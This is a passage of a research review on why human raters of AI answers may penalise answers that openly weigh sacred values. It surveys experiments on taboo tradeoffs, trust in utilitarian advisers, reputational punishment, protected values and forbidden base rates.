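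An experiment with a different design gives some evidence that people suspect strategic motives. In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014) had participants split money with someone either generously or meanly. Some knew that a trust game would follow and that their choice might matter in it. People trusted generous participants more when those participants had not known about the game. Judges who know that developers train AI systems to win approval might similarly discount a system's declaration that life is priceless.

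*How quick decisions illuminate moral character*, by Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro, reports two experiments in which participants thought better of people who made a moral choice quickly than of those who made it slowly, and worse of people who made an immoral choice quickly. In one scenario, people who returned a lost wallet without hesitation got more credit than those who hesitated. The first pattern matches Robert's ratings when he saved Johnny. The second does not match his ratings when he turned Johnny away, because thinking for a long time did not help him. Perhaps people normally see hesitation as a sign of conscience, but see it as a sign of temptation when the choice is a taboo tradeoff.

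### Trust in people who would sacrifice one to save many

A separate line of research uses sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save five people on a railway track is to push one man off a bridge to his death. People who accept the sacrifice because it leads to a better outcome give what psychologists call a utilitarian response, and people who reject it because killing is wrong give a deontological one.

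*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reviews this work. In a 2016 paper, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett told participants about one person who thought it "better to save five lives than one" and another who thought that killing is wrong even if it has good consequences. Participants rated the second person more trustworthy and trusted them more in a trust game. Several independent groups found the same, as did a 2021 study by Everett and others of trust in leaders during the pandemic in 22 countries.

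Participants in the 2016 studies distrusted the utilitarian less if that person had found the decision very hard. This fits Robert's ratings in the tragic versions of his story, and the footbridge case is also a tragic tradeoff. People might therefore trust an AI answer about the hospital more if it acknowledged what the child would lose.

Researchers disagree about why people distrust utilitarians. Some think refusing to harm someone shows a commitment to other people. Consistent with this, participants in a 2016 study preferred a person who respected others' wishes, even when that meant breaking a moral rule, to one who followed rules regardless of the harm. Others think people distrust utilitarians because they are hard to predict. Turpin and colleagues found in 2021 that people judged utilitarians and non-utilitarians similarly once the utilitarians seemed more predictable. If the second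 view is right, an AI system might recover much of the lost trust by weighing tradeoffs the same way every time.

The distrust also depends on what kind of utilitarian someone is. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 2,086 participants that distinguished harming one person to help others from treating everyone's welfare as equally important. Participants clearly preferred partners who rejected harming one to help others, but their preference for partners who rejected equal concern for everyone was weaker. The hospital answer is closer to equal concern, because it doesn't favour one patient or propose killing anyone, so results from the footbridge dilemma probably overstate how much trust it would lose.

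Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, criticised earlier work for relying on a small set of dilemmas. They examined whether details of the case, such as whether the harm is fatal, affect trust, and concluded that the usual preference for deontologists has exceptions. The preference can also be mistaken. In a real-money trust game described in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, people overestimated how trustworthy those who refused the sacrifice would be.

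Participants in *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* associated utilitarian judgments with competence and deontological ones with warmth, so a rater who wants a competent adviser might prefer an answer that openly weighs the tradeoff. But the paper also cites earlier research in which people who expressed utilitarian views sometimes seemed less moral than people who expressed no clear view. Evasion might therefore be safer than weighing for an AI system being rated on morality.

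None of these comparisons isolates open weighing. The two speakers in a sacrificial dilemma give different reasons and also reach opposite conclusions. A cleaner test would include someone who compares the five lives with the one and still refuses to push.

### Trust in AI advisers

The penalty may be smaller for a machine. Malle and colleagues reported in 2015 that people expect robots to make more utilitarian choices than humans. If judges already assume that an AI system calculates, they should learn little from watching it do so. A machine also has no salary to protect, although its owner may have money at stake.

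Myers and Everett tested trust in AI advisers directly, in four studies with 2,604 participants. In the first, 1,008 people in the UK read advice from either two human experts or two AI systems. One adviser recommended a sacrifice because it "would bring about better consequences overall". The other, in a different dilemma, rejected a sacrifice because of a duty not to kill. In some dilemmas the harm was the means of saving others, such as smothering a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding a group in hiding. In others it was a side effect, such as diverting poisonous gas from a room with several people into a room with one.

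Participants rated how trustworthy each adviser was from 1 to 7. They trusted AI advisers less than human advisers who gave the same advice, were less willing to rely on them in future, and would blame someone more for following them. The kind of advice made no significant difference to trust overall, but participants trusted utilitarian advisers less when the harm was a means and more when it was a side effect.

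Participants' own opinions explain much of this pattern. About 70% favoured the sacrifice when the harm was a side effect, but only 42% when it was a means. Once the researchers adjusted for agreement with the advice, participants trusted utilitarian advisers less in both kinds of dilemma. As with Robert, the conclusion mattered much more than the reasoning. The standardised coefficient was 0.48 to 0.58 for agreement with the advice, but only 0.09 for the adjusted effect of the adviser being utilitarian.

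The penalty for utilitarian advice did not differ significantly between human and AI advisers. This counts against the idea that people excuse calculation in a machine because they expect it, but it isn't evidence that they mind it more. Young and Monroe's 2019 study of self-driving cars also found no such difference, though its participants trusted utilitarian decision-makers, whether human or AI, more than non-utilitarian ones in a dilemma where the harm was a side effect.

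Even when participants in Myers and Everett's study agreed with an AI adviser, they were less confident that they would agree with it next time than they would have been with a human. This is a worry about future reliance, much like player 2's in the envelope game. It should matter less to a rater who picks the better of two answers than to someone choosing an adviser, because the rater won't have to rely on the source of either answer later.

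PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a newer study that compared a warm chatbot with a competent-sounding one. When little was at stake, participants tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy. In serious dilemmas, they credited the competent one with more moral agency, particularly when it recommended accepting harm to one person to save more people. This suggests that careful weighing can improve a machine's standing when lives are at stake, although crediting a machine with moral agency is not the same as trusting it.

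### How distrust could change a verdict

A judge who distrusts a speaker may also doubt the facts in the argument. In the hospital example, suppose the speaker who weighs the options says the million dollars would save two other patients, while the transplant would certainly save the child. A judge who thinks the claim about the two patients is 90% likely to be right, and that otherwise the money would save nobody, expects it to save 1.8 lives and chooses the other patients. A judge who thinks the claim is only 40% likely to be right expects 0.8 lives and chooses the transplant. This second judge doesn't object to comparing lives, but the verdict would look like a penalty for weighing.

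People can also distrust AI advisers in general and still think well of what they write. Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that people rated a language model's moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than a human expert's. People in that study rated the advice itself, whereas Myers and Everett asked about the adviser.

In 2023, Krügel and colleagues came closer to measuring a verdict. They showed participants ChatGPT's advice on a trolley dilemma, labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or a human adviser. Participants found the sacrifice more acceptable when the advice supported it than when it opposed it, and the label made no difference. But they already knew from the story how many people would live or die, whereas a judge of the hospital answers would have to rely on the AI system for those numbers.

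## Condemnation as a signal of the judge's own character

People also learn something about a judge from the judge's verdict on an argument. Suppose a rater judges the hospital example while a colleague watches. The rater may think the answer that compares patients is right, and may have no reason to distrust whoever wrote it. The rater could still feel safer choosing the answer that calls a child's life priceless, because the colleague might question the character of someone who chose the other one.

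If judges mark down open weighing partly to signal their own character, the penalty λ depends on who they think is watching as well as on the answer. Most of the evidence comes from games in which people punish selfishness. It helps explain why judges might react to open weighing, but is less informative about whether the reaction changes their verdicts.

### How punishing can win trust

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, asked why people accept a loss to punish someone who has done them no harm. They answered with a model in which a Signaller decides whether to punish a selfish stranger. A Chooser sees that decision and then decides whether to take the Signaller as a partner. Some Signallers are trustworthy, meaning they do best by cooperating when someone trusts them. The rest do best by exploiting the Chooser, who can't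 tell the two types apart directly.

Some Signallers lose little by punishing and others lose a lot, and the model assumes that trustworthy Signallers are more likely to lose little. One reason is that whatever makes honesty benefit them, such as having neighbours who return favours, also makes them benefit from protecting those neighbours. Trustworthy people also tend to attract more partners, who can shield them from retaliation.

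In an invented example, half of all Signallers are trustworthy. A Chooser gains 1 point from accepting a trustworthy partner and loses 2 from accepting an exploitative one, so accepting everyone loses half a point on average. Punishing is easy for 60% of trustworthy Signallers and 10% of exploitative ones, and only they punish. As a result, 86% of punishers are trustworthy, and accepting them gains 0.57 points on average. Only 31% of non-punishers are trustworthy, and accepting them loses 1.08 points on average. Choosers should therefore accept only punishers, which makes punishing worthwhile for Signallers who find it easy.

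In general, let b be the share of trustworthy Signallers times what a Chooser gains from one, and c the share of exploitative Signallers times what a Chooser loses to one. Punishment can work as a signal in equilibrium if

P(cheap | trustworthy) / P(cheap | exploitative) > c/b

P(costly | exploitative) / P(costly | trustworthy) > b/c

In the example c/b is 2 and b/c is 0.5, while the ratios on the left are 6 and 2.25, so both conditions hold.

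The result changes if Signallers can also do something more revealing, such as helping a stranger. Suppose helping is easy for 90% of trustworthy Signallers and 10% of exploitative ones, independently of how hard punishing is for them. Someone who punishes but doesn't help is then only 40% likely to be trustworthy, and the Chooser should decline. Someone who helps but doesn't punish is 80% likely to be trustworthy. So Choosers can ignore punishment, and Signallers have no reason to take the trouble to punish.

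### What punishers earned

The researchers tested the model on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first stage, one player could share money with another or keep it, and a third could pay to fine the first for keeping it. The Signaller played either the punisher or the player deciding whether to share, or played each role once with different people. In the second stage, the Chooser saw what the Signaller had done, and the two played a trust game like Engeler and Raihani's, in which the Chooser could send money and the Signaller could return some.

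The table compares people who punished or helped with people who could have done so but didn't, in percentage points.

| What the Signaller did | Extra money Choosers sent | Extra money the Signaller returned |
|---|---|---|
| Punished, with no chance to help | 16 | 8 |
| Punished, with a chance to help as well | 4 | −0.3 |
| Helped, with no chance to punish | 39 | 25 |
| Helped, with a chance to punish as well | 37 | 22 |

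Punishers were trusted and proved trustworthy, but mostly when nobody could see whether they would also help. Signallers behaved as if they expected this, since 41% punished when punishing was their only way to make an impression, compared with 30% when they could also help.

Condemning an adviser for weighing lives may earn a judge less trust than punishing selfishness. Participants in Jordan and colleagues' experiments punished people who had kept money for themselves. An adviser who compares one patient's life with others' has kept nothing, so the condemnation will impress only those who find the comparison itself selfish or callous. In their signaling model, punishment must also require a sacrifice that untrustworthy people are less willing to make. Marking an answer down requires no sacrifice, so a careful observer would learn little about the rater from a low mark.

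Other acts often make a person look better than condemning someone does. According to *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation*, people prefer partners who compensate victims to partners who punish perpetrators, and this holds even for people who would rather punish. But a rater can't compensate anyone and can only favour one answer, which is closest to the condition where punishment earned the most trust.

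The envelope game suggests that people can gain trust by cooperating without checking what they would give up, so judges might gain trust by condemning without hearing the other side. Jordan and Kteily (2023) tested this in *How Reputation Does (and Does Not) Drive People to Punish Without Looking*, using punitive petitions on politicised issues. Participants chose whether to read articles opposing a petition, then whether to sign it. An evaluator from their own party saw nothing, saw whether they signed, or saw both decisions. Concern for reputation led more people to sign, including some who had not read the articles. But evaluators preferred signers who had read them, and participants read more when evaluators could see whether they did. Condemning therefore seems to improve a person's reputation, but doing so without considering the other side does not seem to improve it further.

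### Outrage when nobody is watching

Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, argue that reputation can matter even in private, because people carry habits over from ordinary life. Other people usually find out what someone has done, and checking for exceptions takes effort, so many people act by default as if someone were watching. Raters may do the same, even though they often work alone and the AI system that wrote the answers will not think less of them.

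The experiments relied on the finding that punishment is a weaker signal when people can also help. In seven anonymous experiments, 8,440 Mechanical Turk workers rated their outrage at a player who kept 30 cents instead of splitting it. Half of them also had the chance to share their own money with someone else. Outrage averaged 35 out of 100 without this chance and 30 with it, a difference that would not be expected if outrage depended only on the offence. In four experiments with 6,076 people, participants could pay 5 cents to take 15 cents from the selfish player. Of those without the chance to share, 32% did so, compared with 27% of those with it.

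People who had just declined to share might have gone easy on the selfish player out of sympathy or to avoid hypocrisy. To check, the researchers invited participants in one experiment back about two weeks later and gave everyone a chance to share. Even among people who shared at this follow-up, those who had been given a chance to share in the original experiment had been less angry than those who hadn't. The reduction in anger was larger among people who didn't share at the follow-up. The results for punishment were too imprecise to settle the matter.

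Participants' expectations also fit the reputation explanation. Those who could share thought that punishing would do less for their reputation, and this difference statistically accounted for 61% of the effect on outrage in the experiments that measured it. But participants answered the questions about reputation after rating their outrage, so the outrage may have shaped their answers.

Unlike other participants, those who did well on a short test of maths problems with tempting wrong answers punished at about the same rate whether or not they could share. But their outrage ratings shifted at least as much as other people's. Jordan and Rand suggest that careful thinkers override the habit when following it costs them something. Choosing between two AI answers costs a rater nothing, so selecting careful raters might not remove the effect.

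In one experiment, participants rated how much they had worried about seeming like a good person to various audiences, from 1 (not at all) to 7. The average was 2.74 for the researchers who had posted the task, 2.87 for other people and 3.38 for themselves. The participants were paid online workers, so their position was close to a rater's. They worried only mildly about how they seemed to the people paying them and somewhat more about how they seemed to themselves, a worry that anonymity can't remove.

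A shift of five points out of 100 is small, but it captures only part of reputation's effect, since a chance to share presumably removes only some of the motive to look good. The offence was also just a refusal to share a few cents. A version where someone weighs a life against money would be more informative about λ.

### Cleaning up after a forbidden thought

Concern for one's self-image is also central to moral cleansing, which Tetlock and colleagues measured in the same experiments as outrage. They asked the student activists to help fight a fictitious ballot proposition that would have legalised the sale of adoption rights. Half received the request before considering the taboo purchases and half afterwards. Among liberals, willingness to help averaged 4.35 out of 7 for those asked before and 5.68 for those asked afterwards. Among conservatives, the averages were 4.48 and 5.46. The timing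 made little difference among libertarians and socialists, perhaps because libertarians approved of such sales and socialists were already keen to stop them.

Participants who read about Robert could volunteer for an organ-donation campaign. In the taboo versions, willingness to volunteer averaged 5.33 when he thought for a long time and 4.46 when he decided quickly. After long thought, willingness was about the same whether or not he saved Johnny, although outrage was much lower when he did. After seeing the results, the researchers guessed that people could hardly condemn a man who had done the right thing, but felt that it had been a close call and that the next decision might go the other way.

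These participants had only read about somebody else's decision and had done nothing wrong themselves. A rater who reads a comparison between a child's life and a million dollars is in a similar position, and could easily reaffirm the value of life by choosing the answer that calls it priceless. The rater could then reject the answer that weighs the life against the money, even if that answer recommended the transplant.

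Tetlock and colleagues also offered a less dramatic explanation, that people may have volunteered as a sensible response to a problem they had just noticed. The list of taboo purchases may have made students think supporters of such sales were a growing political threat, and Johnny's story may have made people think hospitals needed more organs. This doesn't easily explain the effect of Robert's long deliberation, because the organ shortage was the same however long he took.

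Another of their experiments gives some support to the idea that people were repairing their view of themselves. Participants set a price for home insurance using the fire risk in each neighbourhood, and some then learned that residents of the high-risk area were mostly Black. Racial liberals who learned this cut their price by $190 on average, compared with $22 for everyone else. They also showed more interest in a rally for racial equality and in events such as an African American art show. They were even more willing to help search for a missing student, though this had nothing to do with insurance or race. But that difference was small (6.6 out of 9, against 6.2 for the next highest group), and nobody had to act on any of these stated intentions.

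A judge who has condemned one answer might feel less need to condemn the next. The experiments from 2000 found no clear sign of this. Christian fundamentalists who read speculation that Jesus's life could easily have gone differently expressed as much desire to support religious causes whether or not they had first had a chance to condemn its author. In Jordan and Rand's experiments, a chance to do good did reduce outrage, but the effect was so small that detecting it reliably would take several hundred people per group. The fundamentalism experiment had 225 participants in total, so it could easily have missed an effect of that size.

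### Pressure from other judges

People may also condemn because others would blame them for staying silent. Martin and co-authors studied reactions to people who fail to punish a wrongdoer, using economic games and everyday stories, in *When do we punish people who don't?* Participants consistently punished observers who let an offence pass, but were more lenient towards victims who did the same. Raters are observers, so one who approves of an offensive answer might expect some of the blame for it.

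Tetlock and colleagues predicted that outrage would be strongest when people had to answer to others who shared their values, but they did not test this. *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (Rost, Stahel and Frey, 2016) provides indirect evidence from 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions. Commenters who gave their names were more aggressive than anonymous ones. An audience may have encouraged them, or people with strong feelings may be more willing to sign their comments.

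Approval can teach people to express outrage too. A 2021 study by Brady and colleagues of 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users found that users who received more likes and shares for outraged posts were more likely to express outrage later. Users also adjusted to what was normal in their networks. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* describes earlier work by Brady and others, which found that each word with both moral and emotional meaning raised a tweet's expected retweets by about 20%. Raters may bring habits from social media to their work, even though their verdicts aren't retweeted.

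### What raters stand to gain or lose

Most raters' main audience is whoever decides whether their work is acceptable. An employer can write guidelines, compare a rater's choices with those of other raters or an expert, pay bonuses for agreement, and reject work. On Mechanical Turk, a customer can refuse to pay for a task, and a low approval rate can shut a worker out of later tasks. Ouyang and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's InstructGPT model in 2022, selected raters partly by how well the raters' labels matched the researchers' own.

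Agreement bonuses could lead raters to penalize answers for weighing a tradeoff even when they don't object to the weighing themselves. Suppose a rater earns 10 cents for matching another rater chosen at random. The rater prefers the hospital answer that discusses the tradeoff, but expects 65% of the others to choose the refusal. An honest choice earns 3.5 cents on average and the refusal earns 6.5, so the rater will choose the refusal unless honesty is worth at least 3 cents to them. If most raters reason this way, the refusal will win even if few of them object to the weighing. The same bonus would favour the weighing answer if raters expected most others to choose it.

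When raters' work is checked against an expert's answers, the effect depends on what the expert rewards. If the expert rewards careful comparison, fear of having their work rejected pushes raters to favor answers that weigh the tradeoff, whatever an onlooker might think of them. Vague guidelines are riskier because a rater told to avoid insensitive answers, but not told whether comparing lives is insensitive, has to guess what a reviewer will object to. The answer that refuses to compare may then look like the safer choice.

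Raters who worry most about what others think may be the most affected. Jordan and Rand's participants who were more concerned about their reputation reported more outrage. *Social threat indirectly increases moral condemnation via thwarting fundamental social needs* reports a correlation of 0.43 between social anxiety and moral disapproval. Neither result shows that insecure work makes people harsher judges, because anxious people may differ in other ways.

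No published study appears to have measured whether people who rate AI answers choose them to protect their own reputation. A direct test could give raters pairs of answers that differ only in whether they openly weigh the tradeoff, and tell some raters that a reviewer will see their names and others that nobody can trace their choices. If raters chose the answers that weigh the tradeoff more often in private, the difference would show how much of the penalty λ comes from having an audience. Any remaining penalty could still come from raters' wish to think well of themselves.

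## How protected values change the reading of numbers and evidence

Even a judge who trusts the speaker and has no audience to impress can misjudge an argument about a sacred value because of how they treat its content. The hospital answer that compares patients is much stronger if the million dollars would save 100 other patients than if it would save two. But a judge who thinks no benefit could justify refusing the child's transplant may find both versions equally bad, and then better evidence cannot help the argument.

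Most research on protected values measures which policies people would accept, and therefore their attitudes to conclusions. Only a few studies measured how good participants thought an argument or a piece of research was.

### Protected values and insensitivity to quantity

The questionnaire for protected values asks about one action at a time, so the same person can reject all tradeoffs involving fish but accept some involving forests. In five studies, Baron and Spranca found that people who said no benefit could justify an action also tended to see the rule against it as a moral obligation that applied especially to their own conduct, to get angry at the thought of a tradeoff, and to deny that one was necessary. They also cared less about how much damage the action did, which researchers call quantity insensitivity.

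Lim and Baron looked for the same pattern in 1996 among students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, who judged 20 actions such as logging untouched forests and exporting toxic waste to poorer countries. About 55% of the answers were absolute, meaning that the student opposed the action no matter how great the benefit. The students also said whether each action was worse if twice as many people did it. Of those who opposed an action but would allow it for a great enough benefit, 50% said it was worse, compared with only 36% of those who opposed it absolutely, although the absolute opponents felt more strongly about the issue.

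The 14-point gap is only a tendency, since more than a third of the absolute opponents still thought that numbers mattered and half of the flexible ones did not. Respondents in the three countries gave similar shares of absolute answers, but on different issues. For example, 37% of the Americans and 9% of the Singaporeans said governments should never ban art that some people find offensive. Raters from different countries may therefore ignore numbers on different questions.

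### What happens as the number of lives grows

Suppose one judge follows the rule that a hospital must never refuse a child life-saving treatment. Another has no such rule but considers refusing the child as bad as 50 other deaths. The table shows which use of the money each would favour.

| Other patients the money would save | Judge with the absolute rule | Judge with a weight of 50 |
|---|---|---|
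| 1 | Transplant | Transplant, by 49 lives |
| 10 | Transplant | Transplant, by 40 lives |
| 100 | Transplant | Other patients, by 50 lives |
| 1,000 | Transplant | Other patients, by 950 lives |

The judges agree in the top two rows, so a developer who collected verdicts only on cases like these could not tell the judges apart. Only the judge with the finite weight gives an AI system any reason to find out how many patients are at stake.

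Both judges object to the conclusion and need not dislike open weighing, so both could have a λ of zero in the formula from the first section. The absolute rule keeps q, the judge's view of the answer's quality, from rising with the number of lives. If a weighing answer's q is three units higher, a judge with a λ of 2 still prefers it 73% of the time, but for the absolute judge extra lives add nothing to q.

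People with absolute rules distort some methods of collecting opinions more than others. Baron and Leshner point out that if a survey averages the dollar values people place on a forest, one person who gives it infinite value makes the average infinite. Asking raters to choose between two AI answers limits this problem, because a rater with an absolute rule gets only one vote.

### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

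People with protected values also tend to distinguish between causing harm and allowing it. Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991), participants compared harmful acts with harmful omissions that had the same intentions, motives and consequences. They often rated the omission as less immoral, and those who did tended to say that omissions do not cause outcomes. A few would accept more harm to avoid acting.

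In a vaccine experiment by Ritov and Baron, described in Baron's *Value Analysis of Political Behavior* (2003), participants imagined that flu would kill 10 in 10,000 children and that a vaccine would prevent it but kill some children itself. Most would not vaccinate their own child unless the vaccine's death rate was well below 9 in 10,000. The highest rate these participants would accept was about 5 in 10,000 on average, so they preferred the flu to a vaccine that was somewhat less deadly. Some said they would be more responsible for a death from the vaccine than for one from the flu. Baron calls this reluctance a bias because he judges decisions by their consequences, a standard that many philosophers reject.

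Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected Values and Omission Bias*, found in three experiments that omission bias was larger among people with protected values. One question described a dam that threatened 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them but make two species downstream extinct. Participants said whether they would open the dam and how many downstream extinctions they would accept. Some would not cause even one extinction to prevent 20. In two of the experiments, people with protected values also showed a weak tendency to care less about the number of harmful acts.

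The same hospital decision can look like an act or an omission. If the hospital has already promised the child a transplant, spending the money elsewhere means taking the transplant away, while keeping the promise means the other patients go without. An AI answer could win over a judge with omission bias by describing the case this way, without changing the numbers. Language models show omission bias too, so replacing the human judge with a model would not necessarily help.

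Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found the opposite pattern. Participants more often saw protected values as duties to act than as bans on acting, and those who held such values preferred action. This fits the hospital case, where holding life sacred seems to require a rescue. Participants with strong protected values also gave the same answers however the outcomes were worded, while those with few were easily swayed by the wording. A judge with an absolute rule may therefore be hard to inform with numbers, but also less likely to be manipulated by how they are presented.

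### How firm the absolute answers are

Absolute answers often weaken when someone asks about them. In Baron and Leshner's interviews, students could think of an exception to about half of the rules they had called absolute, but they changed only about 10% of those answers. In a later online experiment with a control group, the share of absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% when participants had to look for exceptions, and stayed about the same (46% and 47%) on questions where they did not have to.

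Participants found an exception to about two thirds of the 51 protected values that the researchers challenged. They then gave up the absolute claim in 17 cases and kept it in 16. Most of the exceptions involved sacrificing some of a thing to save more of it, such as one species to save several, rather than exchanging it for something else. An AI answer might therefore be more acceptable to a judge who holds a protected value if it made clear that the tradeoff was between patients, not between a patient and money.

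Baron and Leshner also tested whether people apply their rules to small risks. If losing a species is infinitely bad, a one-in-10-million chance of losing it is infinitely bad too. Participants imagined they were officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. Its benefits included halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, and its possible harms included rare deaths from allergy and the extinction of wild plants.

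| Chance of harm, with a certain benefit | Approved by people with a protected value | Approved by people without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

People with a protected value approved the wheat much less often, but the size of the risk clearly mattered to them. They may have treated a tiny risk as no risk, so another experiment varied the amount of harm, from one occurrence to 125. The amount of harm also affected people with protected values, about as much as it affected others. The order of the questions mattered too. Participants accepted 36% of the actions that violated their protected values if they judged specific cases first, but only 18% if they stated their principles first. Baron and Leshner concluded that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held".

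Protected values can also conflict with each other. Baron and Leshner asked people to imagine being president and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief or cancer surgery for the poor. In 66% of the conflicts between protected values, participants did not think it immoral to sacrifice either one. In 23%, they said such choices could always be avoided, compared with 12% when the values were not protected. A judge who thinks this way about the hospital may believe it could find the money for everyone, rather than reject the comparison itself.

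Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, showed that even the basic finding about quantity depends on how the question is asked. They gave 74 students the dam problem and two others like it. Half of the students named the largest loss they would accept, as in Ritov and Baron's study. The other half answered yes or no to a series of losses, such as whether they would open the dam if doing so killed 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 species downstream. The researchers scored students as more sensitive to quantity if they would accept larger losses to prevent the original harm.

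Students with more protected values scored lower when they had to name a number (a correlation of −0.57) but higher when they answered the series of questions (0.38). Bartels and Medin suggest that naming a number draws attention to whether to cause any harm at all, while a series of numbers implies that some tradeoff is expected and draws attention to the overall result. They compare this to how someone may refuse to sell a family heirloom at any price but, once they decide to sell, may insist on the best price out of respect for it.

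The scores do not prove that anyone weighed the numbers. As Baron pointed out, a person who would open the dam at every loss in the series gets the highest score, but may prefer to act whatever the numbers are. The lowest scores have the same problem. Each group had about 37 students, so the reversal is better evidence that the measure is unstable than that people with protected values care more about quantity.

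Raters usually compare two answers, which may make them pay more attention to consequences. Bartels (2008) found that people's moral rules influenced their ratings when they judged a harmful decision by itself. When they judged both options together, the total harm affected their ratings, but whether the harm was done or allowed did not. Comparing two AI answers would have a similar effect only if both described the consequences, and an answer that calls the child's life priceless may not mention the other patients.

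Another of Baron's experiments suggests that being a rater encourages absolute answers. People were more willing to make tradeoffs when they imagined being the official solely responsible for a decision than when they imagined answering an opinion survey. A rater is more like the survey respondent, since no hospital will act on their choice.

Some people oppose a proposal even when it meets all their stated objections. *Tetlock and Taboo*, an Econlib blog post, summarises research by Tetlock on markets for organs and for adoption rights, which 90% of respondents opposed. Many worried that the rich would buy everything or that poverty would force people to sell. Tetlock then asked them to suppose that the poor received vouchers, that everyone had a generous guaranteed income, and that every other solution had failed. About 60% were still opposed. The objections seem to have mattered to some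 people, but answering them would not have persuaded most.

Offering money in exchange for a concession on a sacred value can strengthen opposition to the deal. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals that required giving up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Among those who held it sacred, adding a material benefit to the deal increased anger and support for violence, while a symbolic concession by the other side on one of its own sacred values reduced both. The study measured reactions to offers, not judgments of the reasoning behind them. But an AI system that defends a compromise by citing its economic benefits might make some judges more hostile to the compromise, even though those benefits are a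 relevant reason to support it.

### Costs that people deny and statistics they refuse to use

A judge with a protected value may also disagree about the facts. Baron asked people about actions that would benefit a particular person, such as a childless single woman who has a child by cloning herself. Overall, 42% of the answers acknowledged that stopping her would be bad for her, compared with only 10% among people who thought that such cloning should never be allowed. They may have denied the harm because it conflicted with their rule, or adopted the rule because they sincerely believed that cloning would harm her. In Lim and Baron's study, 85% of absolute opponents of an action said that people who defend it as necessary are looking out for themselves, compared with 60% of other opponents. A judge who thinks this may dismiss an opposing argument before considering its evidence.

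In other cases, people accept a fact but refuse to use it. Tetlock and colleagues call a statistic about a group a "forbidden base rate" if it is relevant to a prediction but a community finds using it deeply offensive. They gave 199 students a story about an insurance executive who was considering six towns. In three of them, fire or burglary damaged 10% of homes each year, and in the other three less than 1%. Some students also read that 85% of the people in the high-risk towns were Black and 85% of those in the low-risk towns were white.

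The researchers had measured the students' views on race and divided them into liberals, moderates and conservatives. Liberals who read that the high-risk towns were mostly Black gave the strongest support to charging the same price everywhere, at 6.6 out of 9. Liberals supported it less when the story did not mention race, or when the high-risk towns were mostly white. They were also the angriest group when the executive refused to insure the mostly Black towns.

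The liberals thought the company should not use the statistics even if they were true. They were no more likely than other students to question the figures or to argue that equal prices would be more profitable in the long run. A rater with the same view might accept every factual claim in an AI answer and still mark it down, and a single overall preference would not show why. The students expected that they might have to explain their judgments to the experimenter, so some of their resistance may have been due to having an audience.

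In the home-insurance experiment from the previous section, participants set the price themselves. After learning that most residents of the riskiest area were Black, 27 of 52 liberals, 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives lowered their price. Those who lowered it had just used the same statistic without objecting, so they understood how it applied but had changed their view of whether using it was fair.

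Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, studied a similar refusal. They asked people who is more likely to be a doctor, a man or a woman, after learning that both had performed surgery. The statistical answer comes from Bayes' rule, which combines what the surgery shows with how common doctors are in each group:

P(doctor | surgery) / P(not doctor | surgery) = [P(surgery | doctor) / P(surgery | not doctor)] × [P(doctor) / P(not doctor)]

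Suppose that 60% of the men and 30% of the women on a hospital's staff are doctors, and that doctors are 20 times as likely as other staff to perform surgery. The odds that a man who performed surgery is a doctor are then 20 × 60/40, or 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. For a woman who performed surgery, the probability is 90%. If only doctors could perform surgery, both probabilities would be 100%, and the share of men and women who are doctors would make no difference.

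Cao and colleagues found that participants criticised both the morality and the intelligence of someone who judged a man more likely than a woman to be a doctor. They also shared less money with that person and paid to punish them. Yet participants made the same judgment when asked themselves. People can therefore penalise reasoning that they use themselves. If raters also mark down the intelligence of reasoning they consider immoral, asking them to rate intelligence and morality separately would not fully remove the penalty.

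### When people rate the argument itself

An experiment on religious speculation came closer to measuring the quality of an argument. One claim that Tetlock and colleagues gave students was that Jesus would have had a very different personality if Joseph had left Mary and Jesus had grown up without a father. The students rated how easily they could imagine the premise. They then had to set their own views aside, accept the premise for the sake of argument, and rate how easily the consequence followed. Other students judged similar claims about ordinary people, for example that someone would have developed a different personality if their father had left early.

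The researchers combined the two ratings into a measure of resistance. Christian fundamentalists scored 7.4 out of 9 on the claims about Jesus, compared with 5.4 for students with moderate religious views, but they did not object to the same reasoning about ordinary people. The fundamentalists may still have been reasoning consistently, because someone who believes that God planned Jesus's life has reason to think that Joseph could not have left, or that his leaving would not have changed much. Because the researchers reported only the combined score, it is unclear how much of the resistance was to the premise and how much was to the logic.

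In *Moralization of Covid-19 Health Response* (Graso, Chen and Reynolds, 2021), people in New Zealand rated the quality of a research proposal that questioned either continuing or abandoning the country's policy of eliminating the virus. Both versions contained the same amount of information about methods, but participants rated the proposal lower when it questioned continuing the policy. In a separate study, Americans found the same harms, including deaths and abuses of police power, more acceptable when they resulted from efforts to control COVID-19 than when they resulted from other policies.

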